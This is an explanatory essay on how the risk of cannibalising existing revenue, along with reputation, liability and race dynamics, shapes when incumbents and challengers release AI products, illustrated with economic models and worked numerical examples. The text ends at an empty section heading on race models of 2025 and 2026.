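# How the fear of losing existing revenue affects which AI systems companies release

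## What cannibalisation is and how it can hold back an AI product

Cannibalisation happens when a firm's new product takes sales from its existing one. If a car maker brings out a cheap small car, some of the buyers will be people who would otherwise have bought its larger one. Artificial intelligence raises the same problem for many established companies at once, because AI systems can now do much of the work those companies charge for, such as answering questions, running business software and drafting contracts. Unlike a newcomer, a company in that position has a reason to hold back its own AI product.

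Suppose a free search engine earns its money from advertisers. When someone asks which washing machine is quietest, it shows a page of links and adverts, and an advertiser pays if the person clicks its advert. Now suppose the company uses an AI system to answer in two sentences instead, and the person leaves satisfied without clicking anything. The company has replaced a page that earned money with one that earns less and probably costs more to produce.

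In this market the search company is an incumbent, meaning a firm with substantial revenue from the product that an AI system could replace. A start-up with an equally good AI system and no search adverts is a challenger, meaning a firm with little or no such revenue. A company can be an incumbent in one market and a challenger in another. In early 2023 Microsoft drew only about 6% of its revenue from search, according to an article in The Conversation, so it was close to a challenger in search but an incumbent in office software. Deployment means making an AI system available to users, and it includes the decision whether to release the system as well as the choice of timing, price, limits and default settings.

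How much cannibalisation hurts depends mostly on the monetisation rate, which is the revenue earned per use, and the diversion share, which is the fraction of the new product's use that would otherwise have gone to the firm's old product. Suppose an ordinary search earns 5 cents and an AI answer earns 3. A hundred AI answers bring in $3, but if 80 of them replaced ordinary searches, the company gives up $4 and loses $1 overall, before computing costs. The break-even diversion share is 60%, which is the new monetisation rate divided by the old one. A challenger has no old product to lose revenue from, so its diversion share is zero and it gains from any answer that earns more than it costs. Economists call the incumbent's disadvantage the replacement effect.

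A rival's product changes this calculation. Suppose another company launches a good AI answer, and half of those 80 searches would move to it if the search company offered nothing similar. The search company would lose those 40 searches whether or not it released its own product, so releasing costs it only the $2 it would have earned from the other 40. The product brings in $3, so the company is better off releasing it. An incumbent can therefore have sound financial reasons to hold a product back one year and release the same product the next.

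### Four ways of earning money

Search advertising revenue is roughly the number of paid clicks multiplied by the average price of a click. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that paid clicks rose 6% and the cost per click 7% in 2025. Together, these roughly match the 13% growth in its "Search & other" revenue, which made up $224.5 billion of the company's $402.8 billion total. AI answers could reduce the number of clicks, since a reader who already has the answer has less reason to visit another site. Alphabet also tells investors that AI products need more computing power than its older ones. The damage may appear as slower growth rather than a fall in revenue. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that paid clicks were still growing in the third quarter of 2026, with the cost per click up 4%. Yet Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, gave the lower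 earnings of AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, as one reason why search revenue was growing more slowly, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026).

Business software firms have mostly sold seat licences, which charge a fee for each person with access. A customer with 200 support staff pays 200 fees. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks largely by itself) lets 120 people do the same work, the customer can drop 80 seats, and a vendor that sold the agent has cut its own licence income. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, reported revenue of $41.5 billion for its 2026 fiscal year and about $800 million in annual recurring revenue from its Agentforce agents. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the new business is something like a fiftieth of the old. Frontier's *Salesforce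 and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) describes how Salesforce now sells Agentforce by credits, conversations and resolutions as well as by user, while its competitor monday.com sells seats plus AI credits. Vendors could also lose seats to customers who build their own software. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) examines how far companies can now use AI agents to write their own applications, and puts the time needed at days or weeks. That loss would not be cannibalisation, since the vendor's own product would not have caused it, but it weakens the case for holding back an agent, because a vendor cannot protect a seat that the customer was about to cancel anyway.

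Law firms, consultancies and outsourcing companies often charge by the hour. A tool that cuts a ten-hour drafting job to one hour removes nine hours of revenue, unless the firm raises its rate or charges a fixed price for the result. At a fixed price the same tool raises profit, so the threat depends at least as much on how the firm charges as on the technology. Service firms also have a reason to limit AI that is unrelated to hourly billing. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which firms choose between keeping specialists alongside the AI and letting the AI take over much of the team's work. In the model, firms that keep specialists can charge more, because the specialists improve customisation, checking and accountability.

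Companies that sell AI models charge either a subscription or a fee that rises with use. OpenAI was charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus in 2023. Google offers its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans through its Google One subscription and charges many cloud customers by consumption, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. A new release can reduce the AI revenue these companies already have. A cheaper model that does a job nearly as well will draw customers away from the same developer's expensive one. Metered access also lets outside firms build applications that compete with the developer's own subscription product. A developer that is challenging Google in search may therefore be an incumbent in selling models.

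### Holding back short of refusal

A firm that worries about its old product usually has options between full release and none. The simplest is to delay, which keeps the old revenue coming in but gives rivals time. The firm can also limit release to certain countries, invited users or paying customers. In 2023, The Conversation's article recommended that Google offer AI answers in a test version to people who had registered in advance, see which ways of earning money worked, and then expand. A subtler option is to limit the features, so an assistant inside an office program might draft emails freely but be unable to complete the workflow for which the vendor sells per-user licences.

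If a company puts the AI product behind a separate tab, the old page remains the default and only people who look for the AI system use it. Google has both arrangements, with AI Overviews on the ordinary results page and AI Mode as a separate option. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, described the two as "one seamless search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, which suggests that Google no longer wants to keep them very separate.

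A firm can also protect the old product by charging a high price for the AI system. This deters some of the customers who would have dropped the old product, and recovers part of the revenue lost from those who do switch. Another method is to bundle the AI system with the old product. Google includes its AI system, Gemini, in subscriptions to its Workspace office software, so a customer who wants Gemini in that form keeps paying for Workspace. Finally, a firm can block rival agents. An online shop might bar outside shopping agents from its site so that people keep visiting and seeing its adverts. This protects the shop's existing revenue, even though the shop has neither released nor withheld an AI product of its own.

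### Four reasons that look alike from outside

A company could also take each of these measures for reasons unrelated to protecting existing revenue. For example, a developer worried about safety or short of computing power would limit who can use its product.

Google's first version of AI answers in search, presented in May 2023 as an experiment, shows how hard it can be to separate the fear of losing revenue from other reasons for caution. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, reported that Google did not know whether adverts around AI answers could earn as much as adverts in ordinary search. The product was also slow and sometimes made things up, so it was arguably unready. Sundar Pichai was concerned about harm to users, and gave the example of a parent looking up a child's dose of Tylenol, where "there's no room to get that wrong". Google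 also had reason to worry about its reputation. A few months earlier, Alphabet had lost about $100 billion in market value within 48 hours, after journalists reported a factual error in the announcement of its chatbot, Bard. Kahn also lists reputational risk among the reasons Google had left an earlier chatbot unreleased. Any one of these four concerns would have been enough to justify a cautious launch.

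Reputation spillover is the damage that one product's failure does to a firm's other products. Alphabet warns investors of it in its annual report, which lists harm to its brands and to demand for its products among the risks of new AI services. Concern about harm to users or society is different in principle, since it would remain even if nobody traced the harm to the firm. In practice the concerns can arise together, because an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can injure a child, embarrass the company and show that the system was not ready.

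A company may hold back an AI system because it is unready or too costly to run, which is probably the easiest explanation to overlook. Buyers can also decide against a stronger system, even with no sales to protect. In the model of *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm rationally keeps an older AI system because its controls cannot support a stronger one without lowering the firm's value. The model concerns adoption, not release, but a seller that cannot yet run a system safely or cheaply faces a similar calculation.

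A single cautious act therefore doesn't show which of the four things caused it. The useful evidence is how a firm's caution varies when one of them changes and the others stay roughly the same.

| Reason for holding back | Observation that would point to it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | AI answers appear on questions that few advertisers want and stay off valuable ones, though errors are equally likely and equally serious on both | The firm is just as cautious in markets where it has no sales to lose |
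| Reputation spillover | The firm releases the same system under another brand or through a partner | The firm withholds the system even where nobody would connect it with the firm's name |
| Harm to users or society | Limits are tightest where the possible harm is gravest, and the firm keeps them when they cost it sales | The firm drops its limits when a rival launches, with no new safeguard in place |
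| Unready or costly product | Limits loosen as accuracy, speed or cost per answer improves, with rivals and advertising unchanged | The product meets the firm's own targets for quality and cost, and the firm still withholds it |

Timing is the most tempting of these clues but the least reliable, because a rival's launch changes several things at once. It lowers the diversion share, it may make a failure less embarrassing by getting the public used to AI mistakes, and it shows that people will use an imperfect product. If an incumbent releases its own product soon afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason, so the timing alone doesn't show that fear of losing revenue had been holding the product back.

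Comparing incumbents with challengers has a related flaw, because an established firm usually has both more revenue and more reputation at stake than a start-up. Firms that have one without the other are more informative. In 2023 Microsoft had a famous name but little search revenue, and it put an AI chatbot into its Bing search engine. This is some evidence that a large reputation is not enough to keep a firm from releasing a product. But Microsoft is only one firm, and it had no great reputation in search to damage.

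Outsiders sometimes cannot tell why a company has changed an AI product. In late 2026, two days after Schindler said that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search, an X user posted an image of Google without the AI Mode button. Rijo (2026) asked in *Is AI Mode doomed?* whether this was a retreat or a test, but one post is not enough to tell. If the button had disappeared mainly from searches with expensive adverts, the revenue explanation would be much more plausible. If it had disappeared for a random set of users, that would suggest a routine experiment with the page.

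### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Economic models can show the direction of a motive's effect under stated assumptions, but not its strength at a particular company. Studies of earlier technologies draw on real outcomes, but their findings may not carry over to AI, since selling film is a different business from selling search advertising. The best-known histories also tend to be about spectacular failures such as Kodak's, rather than firms that adapted quietly.

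Company statements describe motives directly, but the people who write them have an interest in how those motives sound. In its annual report, Alphabet says that when developing new products it generally focuses "first on user experience and then on monetization". That may well be true, but a company with the opposite priorities would have good reason to say the same. Internal documents in court records are often franker, but lawyers select them to win a particular case, usually about something other than cannibalisation.

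Financial accounts are harder to slant, but they are not detailed enough to show cannibalisation. Alphabet's "Search & other" line includes adverts in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, and its revenue table does not list AI Mode separately. Revenue growth does not rule out cannibalisation either, because the proper comparison is with what the firm would have earned had it not released the AI product, which nobody observes.

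Prices and contracts show what a firm charges for and what it forbids, although large customers may negotiate different terms and a high price may reflect high computing costs. Release records list dates, countries and limits, but not the reasons for them. Safety frameworks, in which developers publish the tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release, do give reasons, but developers set these commitments themselves and can change them.

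## Economic models of when an incumbent releases a product that hurts its own sales

Economists analysed cannibalisation long before generative AI, while debating whether monopolies invent more or less than competitive industries do. A monopolist has little reason to replace its own product if nobody can challenge it, but if it expects a challenger, it may have more reason to innovate than the challenger does. Uncertainty about who will succeed can make it reluctant again. The classic models concern research spending, but a company deciding whether to release a finished product makes much the same comparison, between its profit if it does and its profit if it doesn't. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) later combined cannibalisation, pre-emption and cost differences between old and new firms in a single model of timing.

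### The replacement effect

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose the invention lowers the cost of making each unit of a product from c to c′. The monopolist's profit rises from P to P′, so the invention is worth P′ − P to the monopolist. Firms in the competitive industry sell at cost and earn no profit. The inventor has no old profit to subtract and collects a royalty on every unit the firms make.

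If even a monopolist using the invention would charge less than the old unit cost, c, the old method doesn't limit the royalty the inventor can charge competing firms. The inventor can then collect the full monopoly profit, P′, which exceeds the monopolist's gain by P, the profit the monopolist was already earning. With a smaller invention, firms could go back to the old method, so the inventor can charge at most the saving, c − c′, on each unit. The monopolist saves the same amount per unit but on fewer units, because it restricts output to keep its price up. Arrow proves that the monopolist's gain is smaller in this case too.

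In a hypothetical example, a company earns 100 a year from its old product and would earn 120 from a new one that replaces it. It gains only 20, so it will turn down the new product if developing and launching it costs more than 20 a year. A newcomer that could earn the same 120 would gain all of it, so it would go ahead at any cost below 120 a year. In the survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) uses the economist Jean Tirole's term for the existing company's disadvantage, the "replacement effect".

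The result depends on strong assumptions. Only the monopolist can invent in its own market, no new firm can enter, and the inventor in the competitive industry has perfect rights over the invention. Arrow regarded a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could attack with their own innovations, as closer to competition than to monopoly.

He also proved the result only for a cheaper way of making the same product. An AI system is usually a new product, and a company can sell it alongside the old one. Gilbert points out that a monopolist can benefit from this by steering different customers to different products and charging each group more than it could with one product. *Product Innovation Incentives* analyses a model in which different products suit different customers. In that model, a monopolist selling both products has a stronger incentive to innovate than a newcomer competing against the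 old product, provided the new product is of higher quality. A search company is in something like this position, since it can show adverts and links to someone shopping for a washing machine and an AI answer to someone asking about tax law. According to Gilbert, the newcomer more reliably has the stronger incentive when competition in the old product is intense and the new product makes the old one obsolete.

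Few AI markets have an incumbent as secure as the one in this model. The closest are probably vendors of business systems that hold a customer's records and that outside AI agents can access only with the vendor's permission. Such a vendor can consider how much its own agent would reduce seat-licence sales without much fear that a newcomer will soon sell the same customer a similar agent. Google's search business was closer to this position before chatbots could answer questions well. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, attributes Google's dominance to network effects, in which more users supply more data, which improves the results and attracts more users. The paper finds no such effects in AI models so far, though it warns that they could develop if companies feed user data into the models. If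 that is right, the network effects that kept rivals out of search give Google much less protection against AI answers.

### The pre-emption motive

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that only the monopolist could invent. In their model, a monopolist and a potential entrant compete for the patent on a new technology. The firm that spends more is certain to get the patent, so the contest works like an auction.

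If the incumbent in the earlier example wins the patent, it remains a monopolist and earns 120. If the entrant wins, the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns 50 from the old product while the entrant earns 45 from the new one. The incumbent therefore gains 70 by winning, and the entrant gains 45. The incumbent will outbid the entrant, even though the same new product was worth only 20 to it when nobody threatened its market. Its old profit of 100 made it reluctant before, but no longer counts against the new product because the incumbent cannot keep that profit if the entrant wins.

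The incumbent can bid more than the entrant because competition lowers total profit. Two competing firms earn 95 between them, whereas a monopolist earns 120. The difference of 25 equals the gap between the two bids, 70 and 45. As long as a monopolist earns more than two competitors together, the incumbent gains more by keeping the entrant out than the entrant gains by coming in. This advantage disappears if the new product is so much better that nobody buys the old one. The incumbent would then earn nothing if it lost the bidding, and the entrant would earn 120 if it won, so both would bid up to 120.

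An incumbent that wins the patent doesn't have to use it. Suppose an incumbent with a monopoly earns 100 from its old product and would earn only 95 from the new one. It would still bid up to 50 to keep the patent from the entrant, who would bid no more than 45. It could then shelve the new product and keep earning 100. The threat of entry can therefore speed up invention without speeding up release, if the incumbent can get exclusive rights.

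Stephen Salant raised a further objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982). He argued that the result depends on firms being unable to sell a patent after winning it. If they can, an entrant that is better at research wins the race and sells the patent to the incumbent. In his example, the patent is worth 45 to the entrant and 70 to the incumbent, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. An incumbent that expects to buy or license a successful newcomer's technology therefore has less need to develop it first. Large technology companies can often make such purchases if competition authorities allow them.

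The number of incumbents also matters. Gilbert describes work by John Vickers on an industry with many similar firms, where a small improvement is worth more to a newcomer than to any of them. An existing firm that gets the improvement earns slightly more than before, while a newcomer goes from no profit to a whole firm's profit. Law and consulting look more like this than like a monopoly. No single law firm can preserve hourly billing by controlling a drafting tool, so it has a much weaker motive to pre-empt newcomers than a dominant search company does.

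AI companies can seldom exclude rivals as a patent does in the model. If a search company launches AI answers first, other companies can still launch theirs. Suppose the entrant will come in anyway, and the incumbent would earn 60 with an AI product and 50 without one. Releasing the product is then worth 10 to the incumbent, far less than 70. The incumbent has a reason to release its product once a rival exists, but little reason to hurry before then. An exclusive contract to supply the default assistant on a popular phone would be closer to the patent, since only one firm can win it. The incumbent with the most to lose should be willing to bid the most for that contract.

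An incumbent might also keep a rival out by committing to a low price. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an AI developer selling over two periods to a company that builds products on its model. The developer publishes its second-period price before a rival decides whether to enter, and a low enough price makes entry unprofitable. Once the rival has stayed out, the developer would prefer to charge more, so the low price deters entry only if the developer can't raise it later. A long-term supply contract could prevent an increase, but an ordinary price list probably couldn't.

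### Uncertain discovery

In the auction, an extra dollar of spending can turn certain defeat into certain victory, but research rarely works that way. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982; journal version 1983), Reinganum instead assumed that spending raises a firm's chance of success in any given month without guaranteeing it. The probability that a firm has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), where h is its success rate. This process is memoryless, so a firm that has been trying for five years is no closer to success than one that starts today with the same success rate.

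The incumbent now has a reason to go slowly, because it earns its old profit until one of the firms succeeds. Suppose that profit is 100 a year, and that the winner will earn 120 a year forever and the loser nothing. At an interest rate of 10%, winning is worth 1,200. Suppose also that each firm has a success rate of 0.2 a year, and ignore research costs. Before either firm succeeds, the challenger's position is worth 480, which is its expected yearly winnings of 240 divided by 0.5 (the interest rate plus the two success rates). The incumbent's position is worth 680 because of its existing profit. Success today would therefore raise the challenger's value by 720 but the incumbent's by only 520. As a result, the incumbent spends less on research, and the challenger is more likely to win. Reinganum concluded that lasting monopoly was less of a concern than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested.

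Her result is clearest when the invention makes the old product worthless, as in this example. When the old product remains a close substitute, Gilbert reports plausible numerical cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate, even though discovery is still uncertain. Her result also depends on the assumption that past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of success. If experience does make success more likely, a firm that is ahead may discourage its rivals from trying, or it may reduce its effort and rely on what it already knows, which gives a follower the chance to catch up. Gilbert's survey includes models with each outcome.

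This reasoning applies best to AI research that would replace an existing product if it succeeded, but whose date of success nobody can predict, such as research on an agent that could do the whole job of a business application. It applies less well to a finished AI system awaiting release, because the company already has the invention and the main uncertainty is whether a rival will release something similar.

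### A release rule per use

For a finished product, the incumbent's choice comes down to what it gains or loses each time somebody uses the new product. Let d be the diversion share, and let e be the part of it that a rival would take if the firm released nothing. The old product only loses the remainder, d − e, because of the release, so:

**gain per use = new margin − (d − e) × old margin**

A margin here is revenue per use minus running costs such as computing. Suppose an ordinary search earns a margin of 4 cents, an AI answer earns 1 cent, and each AI answer replaces 0.8 of one of the company's ordinary searches (d = 0.8). With no rival to take those searches (e = 0), the company earns 1 cent per AI answer but loses 3.2 cents of search margin, a net loss of 2.2 cents. If a rival would take 0.6 of a search anyway (e = 0.6), the company gives up only 0.2 of a search per answer, or 0.8 cents,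 and gains 0.2 cents. A challenger with no existing searches to lose (d = 0) gains 1 cent per answer whether or not other rivals exist.

| Situation, with an old margin of 4 cents for the incumbent | New margin (cents) | d | e | Result per use (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent with no rival | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Incumbent with a strong rival | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Incumbent with no rival, AI product mostly for new kinds of question | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
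| Incumbent with no rival, AI product that earns more | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Challenger | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The rule predicts that an incumbent will wait while it has no serious rival and then release quite suddenly. In the example, release becomes more profitable than waiting when e, the share of use a rival would take, passes 0.55. At a share of 0.5, the incumbent is better off waiting by 0.2 cents per use, while at 0.6 release is worthwhile. Managers who apply the same calculation throughout may therefore look complacent before the threshold and panicked after it.

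The possibility of a rival usually doesn't justify early release. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that a rival with an e of 0.6 will appear this year. The expected e is 0.3, and releasing now would lose 1 cent per use on average. The chance would have to exceed nine in ten for early release to pay. The company does best to finish the product and keep it ready, as long as it can launch quickly when the rival appears. Waiting is riskier if customers who leave rarely come back, because the company then loses their future use as well. This calculation also leaves out the fixed cost of a launch, which can make release unprofitable when the gain per use is small.

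An incumbent can also change the product so that releasing it is profitable even without a rival. One way is to lower d by aiming the AI system at tasks people would not have used the old product for. The Bruegel working paper notes that AI is better at complex questions that ordinary search cannot answer, and that search companies have begun switching between answers and links on the same page depending on the query, though that design also suits users. A company can also apply the rule separately to each kind of query. A question that attracts no adverts has an old margin of about zero, so any AI answer that covers its own costs is worth showing.

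The incumbent can instead raise the new product's margin through cheaper computing, adverts inside the answers or a subscription. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models the choice between adverts and subscriptions. With d at 0.8 and no rival, the new margin in the example would have to rise from 1 cent to more than 3.2 cents to justify release. Google has said that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, but a lower margin alone does not make release a mistake, because d and e matter as much.

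### Models of generative AI

*Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to generative AI and studies a cost that the release rule leaves out. Its model includes the people who write the web pages from which a search engine draws its answers. In the model, AI Overviews satisfy readers who would otherwise have visited those pages, so the writers put less effort into them. The content gets worse, some users leave, and the search engine's long-term profit falls. In tests of the model on real click data, AI Overviews reduced long-term profit, but citing sources within the answer or paying the writers could increase it in a range of realistic scenarios.

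This is a reason for an incumbent to hold back even if an AI answer earns as much today as a search does. But like the fear of lost adverts, it weakens if a rival's chatbot will answer the question anyway, because the writer then loses the visit whatever the search company does.

In the closest application to frontier developers, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly AI models lose customers. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies, and followed the most capable versions for about a year after launch. The typical one lost 91% of its share of use, and rivals' newer versions accounted for about 84% of that loss. The company's own newer versions accounted for 14%, or about a third under a different assumption about how readily customers move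 between one company's models.

These figures suggest that a developer has little to protect by delaying a successor, because rivals will take most of the old version's share anyway. The figures do not measure the diversion share, which is how much of the new version's use came from the old one. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a developer that stopped releasing new versions would lose more than four fifths of its share within a year. In the release rule, e is probably close to d for these customers.

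The paper also contains a model of the release race, in which two identical developers each decide every month whether to pay for a new release at the technological frontier or let their current model age. Small leads are valuable. In the estimates behind the model, a developer that moves slightly ahead of equally good rivals raises its market share from 27% to 46%, and one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%. The paper describes the race as a pre-emption game. The two developers take turns in the lead and never release in the same month.

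Zhang and colleagues then compare this with a cartel that runs both developers to maximise their joint profit. The cartel releases less often, because part of what one developer gains from a release comes out of the other's sales. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each competing developer releases four times a year and each cartel member three times. At a cost of 4%, the figures are 1.5 and 1.3. Competition raises the release rate in the model by at most half, and sometimes by only a tenth. For costs between 1% and 3%, the model has no stable solution of the kind Zhang and colleagues looked for, so it gives no prediction there.

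According to Gilbert, Reinganum extended the uncertain-discovery model in 1985 to a series of inventions, each of which makes the last worthless. In this version, the latest winner always invests less than its challengers, so the lead should change often. On OpenRouter, however, Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks. Its typical frontier release came one week after a rival's, which looks more like a leader defending its position than one relying on revenue from its old model. But the sample includes only eight Anthropic frontier releases, and Reinganum's assumption that each invention makes the last worthless poorly describes a market where several developers sell good models at once.

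OpenRouter's customers can also leave unusually easily, because switching models takes one changed line of code. The data exclude companies with negotiated contracts and people who pay for a chatbot subscription. For customers who are slower to switch, e is lower and protecting the old revenue is more worthwhile. The two developers in the release-race model are also identical, so it cannot show whether the one with more existing revenue would release later.

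## Economic models of why a firm with less to lose takes more risk

An AI product can fail badly, for example by recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine or wiping a customer's records. Economic models give three reasons why a challenger might accept a higher chance of such a failure than an incumbent would. The challenger has no established business for the failure to damage, it may be too poor to pay for the harm, and it may be in a race where caution would make it lose the lead. A young company can fit all three descriptions, but the reasons are independent. If it raises a billion dollars, it can pay for more harm, but it still has no established business to lose and its rivals are no slower.

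### An existing business to damage

A new product can reduce a firm's existing revenue by succeeding (cannibalisation) or by failing (reputation spillover). For example, a software vendor may sell fewer seat licences if its AI agent works well, and may lose the customers altogether if the agent deletes files.

Economists have studied the same restraint in banking. In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) call what a bank stands to lose its "franchise value", the present value of the profits it can expect if it stays in business. They found that between 1986 and 1994, banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk in their portfolios. This fits the argument that firms with more to lose take less risk, although good management could also make a bank both more valuable and more careful.

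In AI, this restraint could also help newcomers compete. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models two companies that each train a simple statistical model on a mixture of examples, some showing the most useful answer and others the safest. The incumbent must meet a stricter safety standard to avoid reputational damage, so it uses a larger share of safety examples and its answers become less useful. More data cannot remove this loss, so a newcomer with limited data can outperform an incumbent with unlimited data. The newcomer needs more data to do so when the safest answers are usually also the most useful. The paper assumes that the incumbent faces a stricter standard, on the grounds that established companies attract more attention from the public and regulators, so its model cannot show how much stricter that standard is.

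### Liability capped by a firm's assets

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls parties judgment-proof if they could cause more harm than they can pay for. In one of the paper's examples, a person with $30,000 in assets who might cause a $100,000 accident will treat it as if it cost $30,000, since the court cannot collect any more. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

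Because a judgment-proof firm can lose no more than its assets, it may take up an activity it should have left alone, and may also spend too little on making the activity safe. Suppose an AI failure would do harm of 500, and extra testing costs 3 and lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 4%. Testing prevents expected harm of 30, so it is well worth doing. But a company with assets of 5 saves only 0.3 by testing, because 5 is the most it can lose. The company would save more than the 3 it spends on testing only if its assets were above 50.

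That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the extra testing, a company that tested would owe nothing after a failure. Testing would then remove the whole 10% chance of losing its assets, so it would be worthwhile for any company with assets above 30. Shavell proves more generally that some firms that would take too little care under strict liability take the proper level of care under a negligence rule. Very poor firms take too little care under either rule.

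Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such requirements may keep out some firms that should be allowed to operate.

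### A release rule for risk

A simple rule can combine the existing business with the cap on liability. Let p be the chance of serious failure and B the firm's benefit if the product works. V is the value of its existing business, and s is the share of V that a failure would destroy. H is the harm to other people, and A is the firm's assets. A firm that cares only about its own profit releases the product when:

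**(1 − p) × B > p × (sV + the smaller of H and A)**

The firm is therefore willing to release a system if its chance of failure is at most B / (B + sV + min(H, A)).

Suppose B is 10, H is 500, and firms consider only their own gains and losses, not the harm itself. A start-up with no existing business and assets of 5 can lose only 5, so it releases if the chance of failure is below about 67% (10 divided by 15). An incumbent with assets above 500 and an existing business worth 1,000, a fifth of which is at risk, could lose 200 in business and 500 in damages, so it releases only if the chance of failure is below about 1.4% (10 divided by 710).

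| Highest failure chance the firm accepts | Assets of 5 | Assets above 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No existing business | 67% | 2.0% |
| Existing business of 1,000, a fifth of it at risk | 4.7% | 1.4% |

Either an existing business or large assets alone would explain most of the gap, so comparing a rich incumbent with a poor start-up cannot show which one matters. Smaller failures make the two easier to tell apart. If the harm were only 3, the start-up could pay in full, and its lack of assets would make no difference. But an embarrassing mistake can badly damage a firm even if it injures nobody, as the error in Alphabet's Bard announcement did. So for everyday mistakes, the existing business is probably the stronger restraint.

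Cannibalisation lowers B, the firm's gain from releasing compared with not releasing. If the incumbent's AI product earns 10 but takes 8 from its old product, B is only 2, and the highest failure chance the incumbent accepts falls from 1.4% to 0.3%. An incumbent that seems unusually concerned about safety may therefore just have little to gain from releasing. If a rival would take the 8 anyway, B returns to 10 and the incumbent accepts more risk, even though the product is no safer.

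More caution is not always better for society. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a rule of the same form, in which a firm earns 1 from a safe product and pays L for an unsafe one, so it releases when the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + L). The paper shows that the firm makes the right choice for society only if its share of the total harm equals its share of the total benefit. Suppose customers in the example gain 20 on top of the firm's 10. Release is then worthwhile for society up to a failure chance of 5.7% (30 divided by 530). The start-up is far too willing to release, but the incumbent is too cautious because it ignores its customers' gain and counts 200 of lost business, much of which would move to other companies.

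### A race in which caution costs the lead

In the models so far, a firm that waits keeps everything it has, but in a race it may lose the prize to a less careful rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

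If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the rivalry between teams. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

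Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lowering s only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

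Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and rivalry | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
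| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Stronger rivalry makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, but it can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If μ (the importance of skill) is 6 and e (the strength of rivalry) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five.

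Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. Teams that know no capabilities, not even their own, choose a safety level suited to an average race. In the model, this is always the safest case. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on μ and e.

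Every team in this model has the same amount at stake, so it cannot show that a challenger would be more reckless than an incumbent. The two might differ in the rivalry term, e. A company with a profitable business that AI doesn't threaten can tolerate a rival's success, so its e is low. A start-up that will close if it loses has a high e, but so does an incumbent whose main product the winner would replace.

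### Race models of 2025 and 2026

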